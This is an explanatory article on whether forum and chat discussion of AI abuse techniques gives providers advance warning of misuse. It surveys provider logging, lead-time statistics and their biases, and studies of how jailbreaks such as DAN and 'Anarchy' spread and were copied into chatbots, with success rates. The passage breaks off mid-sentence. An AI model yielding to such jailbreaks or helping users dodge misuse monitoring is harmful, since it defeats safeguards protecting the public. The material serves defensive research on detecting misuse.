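# Does online discussion of new AI abuse techniques give warning of their use?

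## What counts as chatter, misuse and lead time

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large AI models on their own computers and let people use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Each company sets rules for its customers and trains its models to refuse requests that break those rules. Some people break them anyway, for example to write scam messages, malicious software or posts for fake social media accounts. Some also discuss their methods on hacking forums, in chat groups on apps such as Telegram, on darknet sites (which visitors can reach only through anonymity software such as Tor) and on ordinary social media. Much of this discussion is public, and some of it may appear before the abuse reaches an AI company's service. If it reliably appeared early enough, a company could block a method of abuse before most abusers had heard of it.

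Anthropic wrote in *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025) that it monitors channels where bad actors might operate, "including social media, messaging platforms, and hacker forums", as part of a wider effort to find abuse that its existing detection systems might miss. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists four ways it learns of cases: detection tools, enforcement staff, partners who share intelligence, and "the open source", meaning public material. The page gives no proportions, so an outsider cannot tell how many investigations started with a forum post.

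Chatter is discussion of an abuse technique outside the AI service concerned, whether on a forum, a chat server, a darknet site or social media. A technique is a reusable way of abusing an AI system, such as a jailbreak or a fraud workflow. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give output that its safeguards would normally block. A fraud workflow is a recipe for using a chatbot at several steps of a scam. One scammer's use of the recipe is not itself a technique. On-platform misuse is use of an AI service against its rules. In principle, it is visible in the records of the provider, the company that runs the service, but those records have large gaps.

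### What a provider can and cannot see

A provider has some information about each account, such as its email address, and handles every prompt and output. Anthropic checks this traffic in real time with classifiers, which are models that each detect one kind of violation. It also condenses many exchanges into summaries to catch behaviour that looks harmless in any single message.

How far back a provider can look for misuse depends on how long it keeps its logs. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these can include prompts, responses and classifier results. Anthropic set the same period for its most capable models from June 2026, including for business customers who had previously used its models with no retention. It explained in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only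 when someone can look at many requests together.

Other business customers have arrangements under which the provider holds no such log. Under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, except for suspected child abuse images. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for patterns across such a customer's requests, but OpenAI's staff would receive only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic announced a similar scheme in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, in which the logs can be stored in the customer's own cloud account and the flags go to the customer. An analyst who reads about a technique on a forum may therefore have no logs to check for whether anyone has already tried it from these accounts.

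Even a complete record can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, places a meaningful share of the activity it covers in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that might be innocent or might not. The answer often depends on what the user does with the output afterwards, which the provider cannot see. OpenAI wrote that it was "not able to independently verify any off-platform activity" by one group of malware developers. Another group, writing in Chinese, used ChatGPT to look into automating phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords and similar information) with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model.

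OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a clearer case. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement tried to use ChatGPT to plan a covert online campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit internal status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Without those reports, OpenAI would presumably have known only about the refused request.

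Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave a bigger gap in providers' records of misuse, because a person who runs one on their own machine sends no prompts to any provider. In the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), who studied cybercrime forums for *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, found that after late 2024 jailbreaks for the big commercial models became hard to find and usually worked for only a few days to a week, and that forum users turned to sharing jailbreaks for offline models. A post about an offline jailbreak can correctly forecast misuse and still look like a false alarm, because no provider will see the misuse.

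Researchers who read a forum cannot see what its members say or arrange in private. For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected eight years of posts from nine fraud communities on Dread, a large darknet forum that hosts discussion but no sales. Some of its boards consist largely of short posts that read like listings and draw few replies. Sundriyal and colleagues presume that the dealings behind these posts move to direct messages or escrow services.

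### Three kinds of chatter

Some of what people write about AI abuse is unrelated to what they will do, so it helps to separate sharing a working technique, advertising a product, and talking about what might be possible.

Posts that share a working technique come closest to a warning, because they contain what a reader needs to commit the misuse. They are also the easiest chatter to check, since an analyst can try the technique the same day. Hughes and colleagues saw forum users swap and request jailbreaks throughout their data, which run to July 2026, and the methods had become increasingly elaborate by then. But many jailbreaks work only briefly, so a post may describe one that stopped working before anyone at the provider read about it.

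Advertisements are harder to classify. Until late 2024, sellers on most of the major cybercrime forums offered "Dark AI", chatbots that supposedly had no safeguards and had been given extra training for crime. One advert from early 2023 promised anonymity and help with every kind of illegal activity. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that buyers had succeeded with these tools, and people who said they had built one of the best-known products later conceded that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Such an advert shows that somebody expects demand, and perhaps little else. In 2026 the same researchers noticed more sellers advertising non-existent access to Claude. In mid-2023, however, a seller was offering non-consensual nude images at a dollar each, from a system that he and his partners said they had already built. If he was telling the truth, the misuse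 had begun before the advert appeared.

The forums also have many long threads about what might be possible, such as the future of AI-driven crime or the use of deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of a real person) in commercial fraud. Such threads name no method that a provider could block, and they may be about past misuse rather than future misuse. Hughes and colleagues found that when forum users discussed voice cloning and deepfaked video as tools for deceiving people, they were mostly discussing stories from the cybersecurity press. In those threads, the chatter began only after the misuse had been detected and then reported in the news.

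Counting posts that mention AI mixes all of this together. Sundriyal and colleagues searched Dread for 32 AI-related expressions, and the earliest match was from April 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, because people there were already discussing machine learning. Treating that post as the "first mention" would wrongly make it a four-year warning of chatbot fraud.

### The order of events

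Six events matter in the history of a technique: invention, first private sharing, first public post, first use on a provider's service, first detection by the provider, and wide use. They do not reliably happen in that order.

Someone who invents a jailbreak for a commercial chatbot will nearly always try it on that chatbot while developing it, so first use comes before any post about it. The exception is a jailbreak developed on a different model that turns out to work on this one too. With a fraud workflow, a post can come before first use, since a person can write one up and sell it without ever having run it. People also post about what they have already done. OpenAI linked the malware developers in its October 2025 report to Russian-speaking criminal groups because it saw them posting evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel.

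Wide use can also follow detection. In November 2025 Anthropic documented a method for running largely autonomous cyberattacks, which it had found in one suspected state-sponsored campaign. By September 2026, when Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, the company had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of the tooling. Anthropic's first publication came before this spread, but the company does not say whether any forum post did.

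Detection and disclosure have separate dates too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, probably to train a competing model. OpenAI traced the earliest activity to the first week of July 2026 and published on 30 September, saying it had identified the campaign "recently". Using the publication date would place the start of the misuse nearly three months too late.

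### Lead time

Lead time is the date of a stated misuse event minus the date of the first chatter about the technique. It is positive if the chatter came first and negative if the misuse did. Lead time can't be calculated until someone specifies the misuse event, and an invented case shows how much the choice of event can change the result.

Suppose a fraudster devises a jailbreak and first gets it to work on a provider's service on 3 March. On 10 March he shows it to a dozen acquaintances in a closed chat group, and on 20 March one of them posts it on an open forum. An analyst at the provider reads the post on 24 March, and a search of the logs on 26 March finds the accounts that have been using the jailbreak. On 1 May the number of accounts using it in a single day passes a hundred, the provider's threshold for wide use. Strictly, the first chatter is the message in the closed group on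 10 March, but an observer who reads only open forums will date it to 20 March.

| Misuse event | Date | Lead time from the closed group (10 March) | Lead time from the open forum (20 March) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 3 March | −7 days | −17 days |
| First detection by the provider | 26 March | +16 days | +6 days |
| Wide use | 1 May | +52 days | +42 days |

Three people who had read the same open forum could truthfully report that the chatter gave six weeks' warning, that it gave six days' warning, or that it came two and a half weeks too late. The six-day figure, which is measured to first detection, is the least informative of the three. The provider found the misuse because its analyst had read the post, so a slower analyst would have made the measured lead time longer.

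Two further intervals determine whether a lead is useful. Detection delay is the time between an event and an observer noticing it, which in this case was four days for the forum post and 23 days for the first misuse. Response time is how long the provider then needs to put a defence in place. If building and testing a filter takes a fortnight, it is ready on 7 April, 24 days before wide use but 35 days too late to stop the fraudster's first success.

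If the filter holds, wide use never happens, so the lead time to wide use can't be measured. The first use can also be impossible to date. If a log keeps entries for 30 days, the entry for 3 March is gone by early April, and an analyst who got to the forum post in mid-April could not have dated the first use. Statisticians call both cases censoring, which means that a lag is not fully known because one of its events fell outside the observation period or has not happened. Censoring is one of several things that distort measured lead times.

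Coverage and precision measure how well a monitor does over many techniques. Coverage is the share of misused techniques that people had discussed beforehand in a place the monitor collects from. Precision is the share of warnings that are followed by the misuse they warn of. If people misuse ten techniques, four of which had been discussed beforehand on the monitor's forums, and the monitor issues fifty warnings in catching those four, its coverage is 40 per cent and its precision is 8 per cent. Both figures depend on how lead time is defined. The jailbreak in the invented case counts as covered if "beforehand" means before wide use, but not if it means before first use.

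Real observers seldom have every date, as the company in the invented case did. Hughes and colleagues said explicitly that they were not trying to determine whether anyone had committed crimes with AI. They could see the posts, but not what their writers typed into chatbots. Chatbot providers keep users' prompts, often for a month, and publish a selection of cases. Anthropic describes the cases in its report as the most notable it has found, not as typical misuse.

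## How lead times are estimated and where the estimates mislead

Researchers can estimate lead times even when dates are incomplete. The most direct method is to measure the time between the earliest post about a technique and its earliest misuse. Researchers can also compare daily totals of posts and incidents, or follow a list of techniques over time and record what happens to each. Most worked examples come from computer security and medicine.

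### Matching first dates

For technique $i$, with its first chatter on date $C_i$ and the chosen misuse event on date $M_i$, the lead time is

$$L_i = M_i - C_i$$

To calculate a lead time, the analyst must first decide which posts and which incidents concern the same technique. This is fairly easy for software flaws, because each published flaw has a catalogue number that forum users often quote. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) could therefore define the age of a forum post as its date minus the date the US National Vulnerability Database published the flaw. Jailbreaks have no such numbers, and people reword them as they pass them on, so two analysts may disagree about whether a prompt from March and a prompt from May are the same jailbreak. A loose matching rule links more incidents to earlier posts, so it gives longer lead times and higher coverage than a strict one.

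Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, show how much work it takes to date events accurately. They studied how long attackers had been exploiting software flaws before a fix was available, using evidence of exploitation for 3,758 flaws. For each event, they treated the earliest evidence from any source as the latest date the event could have happened. If both events fell on the same day and one had no time attached, they recorded the order as unknown, not as a lag of zero. They also kept positive and negative intervals separate, because averaging them together would mix two different populations.

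Only 590 of the flaws had recorded dates for both a patch and exploitation. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy set aside 135 because the exploitation date was only the day a catalogue listed or imported a backlog, and another 89 because the order was unknown. Of the rest, the recorded patch came first for 307 flaws, by a median of 188 days, and the recorded exploitation came first for 59, by a median of 7.6 days.

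An earlier run gave quite different results because 40% of its exploitation dates were dates on which someone had published exploit code (a program that makes use of the flaw), which one collector had stored under the wrong label. Correcting the label cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. Where the patch came second, the median delay fell from 39.5 to 10.6 days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found the error only because they had kept the source of every date. Someone studying AI abuse could make a similar mistake by counting an advert for a "Dark AI" chatbot as misuse.

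The choice of average also affects estimates of lead time. Earlier research on how long exploit code takes to appear found a median of 2 days and a mean of 91. A few very long lags can produce a gap like that, so an average lead time means little without the spread.

### Correlating posts with incidents

Lagged correlation needs no matching. Let $x_t$ be the number of posts on day $t$ and $y_t$ the number of incidents on the same day. For each lag $k$, the analyst calculates

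$$r(k) = \mathrm{corr}(x_{t-k},\, y_t)$$

and takes the lag with the highest correlation as the lead. If $r$ peaks at $k = 14$, posts tend to rise two weeks before incidents do. A peak at a negative $k$ would mean that posts follow incidents. Because the counts pool everything, the result does not describe any particular technique. Posts about one jailbreak could rise a fortnight before incidents that involve another.

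Goyal, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks*, compared attacks on two companies with daily counts of security terms on darknet sites, blogs and Twitter. They tested counts from 0 to 30 days before the attacks and kept the lag with the highest correlation. This makes sense for choosing forecast inputs, but it can't show that posts follow attacks, because they didn't test lags in which posts came after attacks. If forum users mostly react to attacks in the news, the correlation may actually peak five days after an attack, and the method would still select a lag from 0 to 30 days before it.

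Sometimes researchers choose the lead time rather than measure it. *Predicting enterprise cyber incidents using social network analysis* (Sarkar, Almukaynizi and colleagues, 2018) used about a week of forum activity, ending roughly a week before a given day, to forecast whether an organisation would suffer an attack that day. If such a forecast beats chance, week-old activity carries some information about attacks, but that doesn't show that discussion typically precedes attacks by a week.

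Testing many series at many lags also produces strong correlations by chance. Deb, Lerman and Ferrara (2018), in *Predicting Cyber Events by Leveraging Hacker Sentiment*, used three programs to score the mood of posts on 113 hacking forums, then compared the scores with three types of attack on each of two defence companies, at every lag from 0 to 30 days. If every forum had enough posts, there would be 113 × 3 × 3 × 31, or 31,527, correlations per company. At the usual 5% threshold, about 1,600 of them would look significant even if the forums were unrelated to the attacks.

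Deb and colleagues were stricter. The 11 best signals they list for one company all have p-values below 0.0001, a level that about three signals should reach by chance alone. But they had smoothed the scores with a seven-day running average, so each day's value shares six days of data with the next. An ordinary p-value treats the days as independent, so it will be too small. They found it encouraging that several nearby lags had low p-values for the same forum, but smoothing would give neighbouring lags similar p-values anyway. Their later month-by-month forecasts are a better test of the signals.

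This problem can arise without smoothing. Yuan and Shou (2022), in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, simulated pairs of populations that did not influence each other, but in which each population's size depended on its own recent past. A popular significance test, which shuffles the order of one series, found a relationship in 30% to 92% of the simulations, when it should have found one in 5%. Forum activity and misuse counts very probably depend on their own recent past too.

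A Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, asks whether past posts improve a forecast that already uses past incidents. In its linear form the model is

$$y_{t+1} = c + \sum_{k=0}^{n} \left(\alpha_k x_{t-k} + \beta_k y_{t-k}\right) + \varepsilon_t$$

where $c$ is a constant, the $\beta_k$ are the weights on past incidents, the $\alpha_k$ are the weights on past posts, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random error. If any $\alpha_k$ differs reliably from zero, posts are said to "Granger-cause" incidents. The analyst should then swap the two series, because incidents may predict posts just as well or better.

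Despite the name, a positive result does not establish a cause. Yuan and Shou point out that an unobserved third factor will also produce a positive result if it affects the first series before the second. The release of a new AI model, for instance, might prompt forum posts the next day and misuse the next week. Something similar may happen with software flaws. In *Cream Skimming the Underground*, roughly 60% of forum activity about a flaw occurred very close to its official publication. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022), which studied campaigns by advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who pursue chosen targets over long periods), found that roughly 27% of the flaws were first attacked within a month after publication. Forum posts can still give warning of misuse when both merely follow from a model's release, but a provider could get the same warning sooner from the release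 date.

Wide time steps can also hide a lead. If posts precede incidents by three days, weekly totals will often put both in the same week. Yuan and Shou describe this loss of signal and also show that noisy counts can create false relationships and conceal real ones.

### Following techniques forward

Matched dates say nothing about techniques that nobody has used yet, and totals do not distinguish one technique from another. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, keeps the unused techniques in the calculation. The analyst starts a clock for each technique at its first post and stops it at first misuse or when observation ends. At each time $t_j$ when some technique is first misused, let $n_j$ be the number still unused and under observation just beforehand, and $d_j$ the number first misused then. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still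 unused after time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

A technique that researchers can follow for only 40 days counts toward $n_j$ for those 40 days and then drops out. This works as long as the reason it drops out is unrelated to its chance of misuse.

A technique that the provider blocks before anyone misuses it has not merely dropped out of view. Medical statisticians call this a competing event. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, explain it with breast cancer patients who die of something else and so can no longer die of breast cancer. The share misused by time $t$ is then

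$$F(t) = \sum_{t_j \le t} S^{*}(t_{j-1})\,\frac{d_j}{n_j}$$

where $S^{*}(t_{j-1})$ is the share that had been neither misused nor blocked before $t_j$.

Suppose forum users post 100 techniques at the same time. During the first week people misuse 10 of them, and at the end of the week the provider blocks 40 more. During the second week people misuse 10 of the remaining 50. An analyst who treats the blocked techniques as ordinary dropouts calculates the share misused as 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. The second formula gives 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.20, or 20%, which matches the actual count of 20 out of 100. The 28% figure estimates how much misuse there would have been without blocking, but only if the provider chose what to block at random. Providers presumably block the techniques they most expect people to use, so the true figure without blocking would probably be higher than 28%.

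Some techniques will never be used. They stay in the calculation until observation ends, and if there are many of them, $F(t)$ levels off well below 100%. Others were in use before anyone posted about them, so the posts gave no advance warning, and the analyst has to count these techniques separately. This group can be large. *Software Updates Strategies* measured from the official publication of each flaw and found that attackers had already exploited about 40% of the flaws by then. Dropping those cases would make publication look like a far better warning than it was.

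### Which way the errors push

Nearly every recorded date is later than the event itself. If an analyst dates the first chatter $a$ days late and the misuse $b$ days late, then

$$\text{recorded lead} = \text{true lead} + b - a$$

Late detection of misuse makes the lead time between online discussion and first use look longer than it was. Public-health researchers have seen a similar effect when testing sewage for the virus that causes COVID-19, which can reveal an outbreak before clinics report it. *Application of machine learning for multi-community COVID-19 outbreak predictions with wastewater surveillance* notes that the lead of sewage over clinical reports tends to grow when clinical testing is limited. The lead grows because clinics detect the outbreak later, not because the virus appears in sewage earlier. Similarly, forum monitoring will appear to give the most warning at the AI company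 that is slowest to detect misuse. Expired logs also lengthen the apparent lead if they held records of the earliest uses.

Estimated lead times are usually too short when discussion of a technique began before data collection did. If a technique first appeared on a forum in January and the researchers' archive starts in March, they will date the first discussion to March at the earliest. The estimated lead may even be negative, and researchers will wrongly count some techniques as never discussed. Deleted posts and closed forums cause similar errors. Deb and colleagues believed that some of their results weakened towards the end of 2017 because key forums had gone offline.

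The opposite error, making lead times look longer than they are, can occur when an archive reaches further back than the study. Suppose researchers start in June with a list of techniques that people have discussed but not yet misused. The list would include a technique posted in January and misused in August, but not one posted in January and misused in February. *A framework for leveraging machine learning tools to estimate personalized survival curves* (2022) describes the general problem, called left truncation, in which late entry into a study makes long intervals over-represented.

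If a researcher measures the lead from the date somebody noticed a post, late discovery shortens it. Measuring from the post's own timestamp gives the correct lead by definition but exaggerates how much time a provider had. For example, a jailbreak posted on 1 May and misused on 19 May has a lead of 18 days by its timestamp, even if no analyst read the post until June. This is a reason to record both dates.

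Leaving out techniques that have been discussed but not yet used makes lead times look too short, because the slowest cases are still missing. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from early 2020. The estimated average time from COVID-19 infection to symptoms was 3.49 days from raw data and 4.69 days after researchers allowed for people who had not yet fallen ill. The correction lengthened the implied quarantine from 10 days to 14. When an epidemic is growing fast and delays are long, the uncorrected average can be as much as 50% too low.

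Studies that start from known incidents and look back for an earlier post underestimate lead times when the number of new techniques is growing, because recent techniques make up an outsized share of each month's incidents and have had time only for short leads. When the number is declining, these studies overestimate lead times. Charniga and colleagues recommend starting from the first event, here the post, and working forward, with a correction for cases that are still incomplete.

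An analyst looking back also knows how the fraud worked, and so knows which words to search for and can keep searching until an earlier post turns up. This makes the estimated lead time longer and the coverage higher than a monitor could have achieved at the time. A fixed look-back period limits this effect, but it also rules out any lead time longer than the period.

Researchers may also assume that whichever event they see first led to the other. Epidemiologists face this problem with the serial interval, the time between the start of one person's symptoms and the start of symptoms in someone they infect. The interval can be negative, because people can pass on a disease before they feel ill. For such diseases, Charniga and colleagues advise against inferring who infected whom from the order of symptoms, and they recommend statistical distributions that allow negative values. Researchers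 estimating lead times should likewise avoid inferring cause from order and should allow negative values, which occur when a technique is used before it is discussed online. A researcher who discards these values as mistakes will overestimate the typical lead.

These errors won't necessarily cancel out. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy concluded that the interval they measured from exploitation to patch could be shorter or longer than the true one, because both of its dates could be late by unknown amounts.

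### How often talk becomes use, and how often use follows talk

Even if every date were exact, readers could still confuse the share of discussed techniques that people later use with the share of used techniques that people had discussed beforehand. These shares can be very different.

Suppose researchers know of 200 techniques discussed on forums. People misused 10 of them before the first post about each, and another 20 only afterward. People also misused 30 techniques that nobody ever discussed.

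| Group | Number of techniques |
|---|---|
| Discussed, then misused | 20 |
| Misused, then discussed | 10 |
| Discussed, never misused | 170 |
| Misused, never discussed | 30 |

People used 30 of the 200 discussed techniques, or 15%. Discussion came before use for only 20 of those 30, so a monitor that treats every discussed technique as a warning has a precision of 10%. People used 60 techniques in total, so discussion preceded use for one third of them, which is the monitor's coverage.

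A researcher who starts from the forums can work out the 15% and the 10% but not the one third, because the 30 undiscussed techniques are missing from the data. One who starts from the incidents can work out the one third but will miss the 170 other techniques that came to nothing. One who collects only cases in which a post preceded misuse will find just the 20 successes.

Suppose 20 of 60 misused techniques were discussed online before they were used, with a median lead of 18 days. The other 40 came with no warning, so a company that reads "a median warning of 18 days" as a description of what usually happens would be mistaken, though the reading is reasonable. Only about 10 of the 60 came with 18 days or more of warning. When a new post describes a technique, the chance that misuse will follow at least 18 days later is roughly 5%.

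The 18-day median covers only the 20 techniques that were discussed before people misused them. If the 10 that people misused first are included, the median falls between the fifth and sixth shortest of the 20 positive leads, which could be a few days or even a few hours. The 18-day figure would also stay the same if the forums had discussed 2,000 techniques and people had misused another 300 that never came up there. Discussion would then have preceded misuse for 1% of the techniques discussed (precision) and about 6% of those misused (coverage). Even a lead of 18 days may not be enough time to respond.

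In real data, the true precision could be higher than 10%, because people may have misused some of the 170 "never misused" techniques where no provider could see it.

### What an adequate study would have to record

A study that could answer both questions would need two independently compiled lists. One would contain every technique discussed on a fixed set of forums during a fixed period. The other would contain the techniques in a random sample of a provider's misuse cases from the same period. The cases must not come from searches that began with a forum post, since those would always show the discussion coming first. The researchers would also have to write a rule in advance for when two examples count as the same technique, and the people applying it should not know the dates.

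For each technique on either list, the researchers would record the earliest post, where it appeared, and whether it shared a working method or only advertised or speculated. They would also record when it was posted and when somebody first noticed it. They would need the provider's dates for first use, first detection and wide use, with "wide" defined beforehand, as well as the date of any block and the date anyone last checked for misuse. Where a date is uncertain, they should give the earliest and latest possible values. Every date also needs its source, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's mislabelled collector shows.

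The researchers would also have to document when collection from each forum began and stopped, how long the provider kept its logs, and which accounts could not be observed. Without that information, nobody can tell whether people did not discuss a technique or the researchers missed the discussion.

Every technique should have the same length of follow-up, or the analysis should correct for the difference. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) describes the first version of a tool that estimates the chance of attacks on a software flaw. Its developers used the 12 months after each flaw was published and left out any flaw they had not observed for that long. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) likewise counts attacks after disclosure only if they fall within a fixed period. Three months would probably be enough for jailbreaks that work for a few days, though fraud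 workflows may need longer.

The results should give the size of all four groups and show positive and negative leads separately, with their spread. Forum researchers could supply the dates of posts, but providers hold most of the other dates. Software makers have not set an encouraging precedent. For the 3,758 exploited flaws, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found no published dates showing when anyone reported a flaw to the software's maker or when the maker acknowledged it.

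## Jailbreak prompts: how they spread and when they appear in chat logs

An adequate study would need a record of posts and a record of misuse, and for jailbreaks, outsiders come close to having both. A jailbreak is usually plain text that someone posts on a forum and other people copy into a chatbot, so a researcher with both records could recognise it in each. Public datasets of posts and of chatbot conversations exist for 2023, but the researchers who built them mostly studied one or the other.

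### A year of jailbreak posts

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains the fullest record of the posts. It covers prompts shared between December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat app Discord, three websites where people publish prompts, and two existing datasets. Of the 15,140 prompts collected, 1,405, or about 9%, were jailbreaks.

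Shen and colleagues mostly let the platforms' users decide what counted as a jailbreak. They looked for tags such as "Jailbreak" on Reddit and Discord, and accepted everything on the website JailbreakChat. Three people then labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. A stricter definition would have given a much smaller collection. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) kept only about 900 of 2,674 supposed jailbreaks from the released dataset, JailbreakHub, because many of the others were role-play scripts that served a single purpose.

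Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts, 632 shared only one. Another 28 were active for more than 100 days and shared nine prompts each on average. The most active of these posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days. Together, the 28 accounts shared about 250 prompts, less than a fifth of the total, so an analyst who followed only them would miss most of the prompts.

To group reworded copies of the same jailbreak, Shen and colleagues compared all of the nearly one million pairs of prompts by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They linked two prompts if their similarity exceeded 0.5, then used a standard algorithm to find clusters of prompts with many links to each other and few to the rest. This produced 131 clusters.

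The cut-off of 0.5 was a judgement call. A lower cut-off would have merged some families, and a merged family starts earlier and lasts longer than its parts. Similar wording is also only a proxy for a shared technique, since two people can describe the same trick in different words.

### How the families spread

About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days from first post to last. The larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days.

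Shen and colleagues suggest that effectiveness may explain the difference, because people share jailbreaks that work and write variants of them. Their tests only partly support this. Prompts from the 11 largest families got GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to answer 68.5% of forbidden questions, compared with 64.4% for a sample from the small families. Prompts with a success rate above 95% were about twice as common in the large families (27% against 12%). Family size itself also explains some of the contrast, because a family with 40 prompts has many more chances than a family with two to appear on another site or at a later date. The long durations are, if anything, underestimates, since people were still posting prompts from three of the 11 largest families when collection ended in December 2023.

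Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord. The earliest large family of jailbreaks includes "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), the best-known jailbreak of the period. Shen and colleagues first saw it on one subreddit on 8 January 2023, and its variants began to appear on other subreddits and on Discord about a month later. Jailbreaks typically reached websites last, an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord.

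That average can include only jailbreak families that reached a website, and it best describes the early part of the year. From September 2023, more than 75% of the jailbreaks appeared on websites, partly because people had begun to bundle them with a model and publish them there as ready-made services. Two of the 11 largest families appeared only on FlowGPT, one of the three websites. An analyst who decided in the summer to monitor only Reddit and Discord would have missed both.

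Families that started on Discord took longer to spread to other platforms. One that Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy" took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the comments, they found members asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The family's first recorded post dates from 3 April 2023, so it reached websites around 21 July and Reddit around 23 August. The last recorded post came on 9 September. Someone who read only Reddit would therefore have seen the family only in the last two and a half weeks of the more than five months it was active.

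The 142-day figure may not be typical of private groups, because it comes from one jailbreak family and the Discord servers in the study were not very private. Shen and colleagues found them through a public directory, where they looked at the 20 largest servers that matched the word "ChatGPT". The dataset would not include a jailbreak that stayed in a small group of friends.

More importantly, each of these lags runs from one online discussion to another, so none of them is a lead time. A provider that read the websites instead of Reddit and Discord would lose 23 days, but that figure doesn't show how long it would have before anyone used the jailbreak. Members of the Discord servers may well have been using "Anarchy" on ChatGPT throughout the 142 days, since they would have had little reason to guard a prompt they didn't intend to use.

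At least one of the first dates is also too late. Garbage Day, a newsletter about internet culture, traced DAN to a post by a Reddit user "back in December". This must mean December 2022, since ChatGPT came out on the last day of November. That is between one and five weeks before Shen and colleagues' first sighting. Their jailbreaks from r/ChatGPT, the largest subreddit they used, begin only in February 2023, perhaps because their method depended on tags that users had not yet adopted. Since the first date for even the most famous jailbreak can be off by weeks, the dates for obscure ones are very uncertain.

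### Known jailbreaks in real conversations

AI companies do not publish their users' conversations, so research on actual use relies on people who agreed to share theirs. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) set up a public web page that gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, to anyone who agreed to have their chats recorded and released. Between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024 they collected about a million conversations, each with its date and time, from 204,736 IP addresses.

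Many of the jailbreaks in these conversations were exact copies of prompts circulating online. Zhao and colleagues counted how often the seven most prominent ones appeared. They treated each IP address as one user and called an attempt successful if either of two automatic classifiers flagged the chatbot's reply as harmful.

| Jailbreak | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
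| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

DAN had by far the most users and by far the lowest success rate, probably because it was the best-known jailbreak. Its fame attracted curious beginners and gave OpenAI the most reason to train against it. The measure is also biased against DAN, because the classifiers look for sexual, violent or hateful text. Using DAN to get a stock market prediction or confident legal advice would therefore count as a failure. Several of the other prompts were evidently written to produce sexual content, which the classifiers catch most often. Such content made up 88.5% of the user messages that one classifier flagged.

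The date a jailbreak reached "wide use" can depend on whether one counts uses or users. Narotica has the most uses in the table, but they came from a fairly small group of people who used it repeatedly. A jailbreak could reach 1,000 uses months before or after it reaches 200 users.

These counts show that people copy public jailbreaks into chatbots, which is the minimum requirement for online discussion to be worth monitoring. They don't show whether the jailbreaks were posted or used first, because Zhao and colleagues give totals without dates of first use. For DAN, the logs couldn't settle the order anyway, since recording began four months after the first Reddit post. Zhao and colleagues also chose the seven jailbreaks for their prominence, so the table would omit one that a careful person used 20 times and never shared.

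### The study of two million conversations

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examines whether jailbreaking takes more sophistication than ordinary chatbot use, and whether it has become more sophisticated over time. The study covers 2,224,629 conversations from six public datasets. Nearly 90% of the conversations come from WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. The rest include chats that people chose to share publicly and records from two contests at the DEF CON hacker conference.

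The researchers looked for jailbreaks with a classifier that scores how toxic a message is. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's messages scored above 0.5, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's did. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, together about 5% of all conversations. They then took a balanced sample of 103,981 conversations and measured the users' messages in a dozen ways, such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how well the text compresses.

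With samples this large, almost any difference is statistically significant, so Creo and colleagues sensibly looked at the size of the differences. They used Cliff's delta, which for values $X$ and $Y$ drawn at random from two groups is

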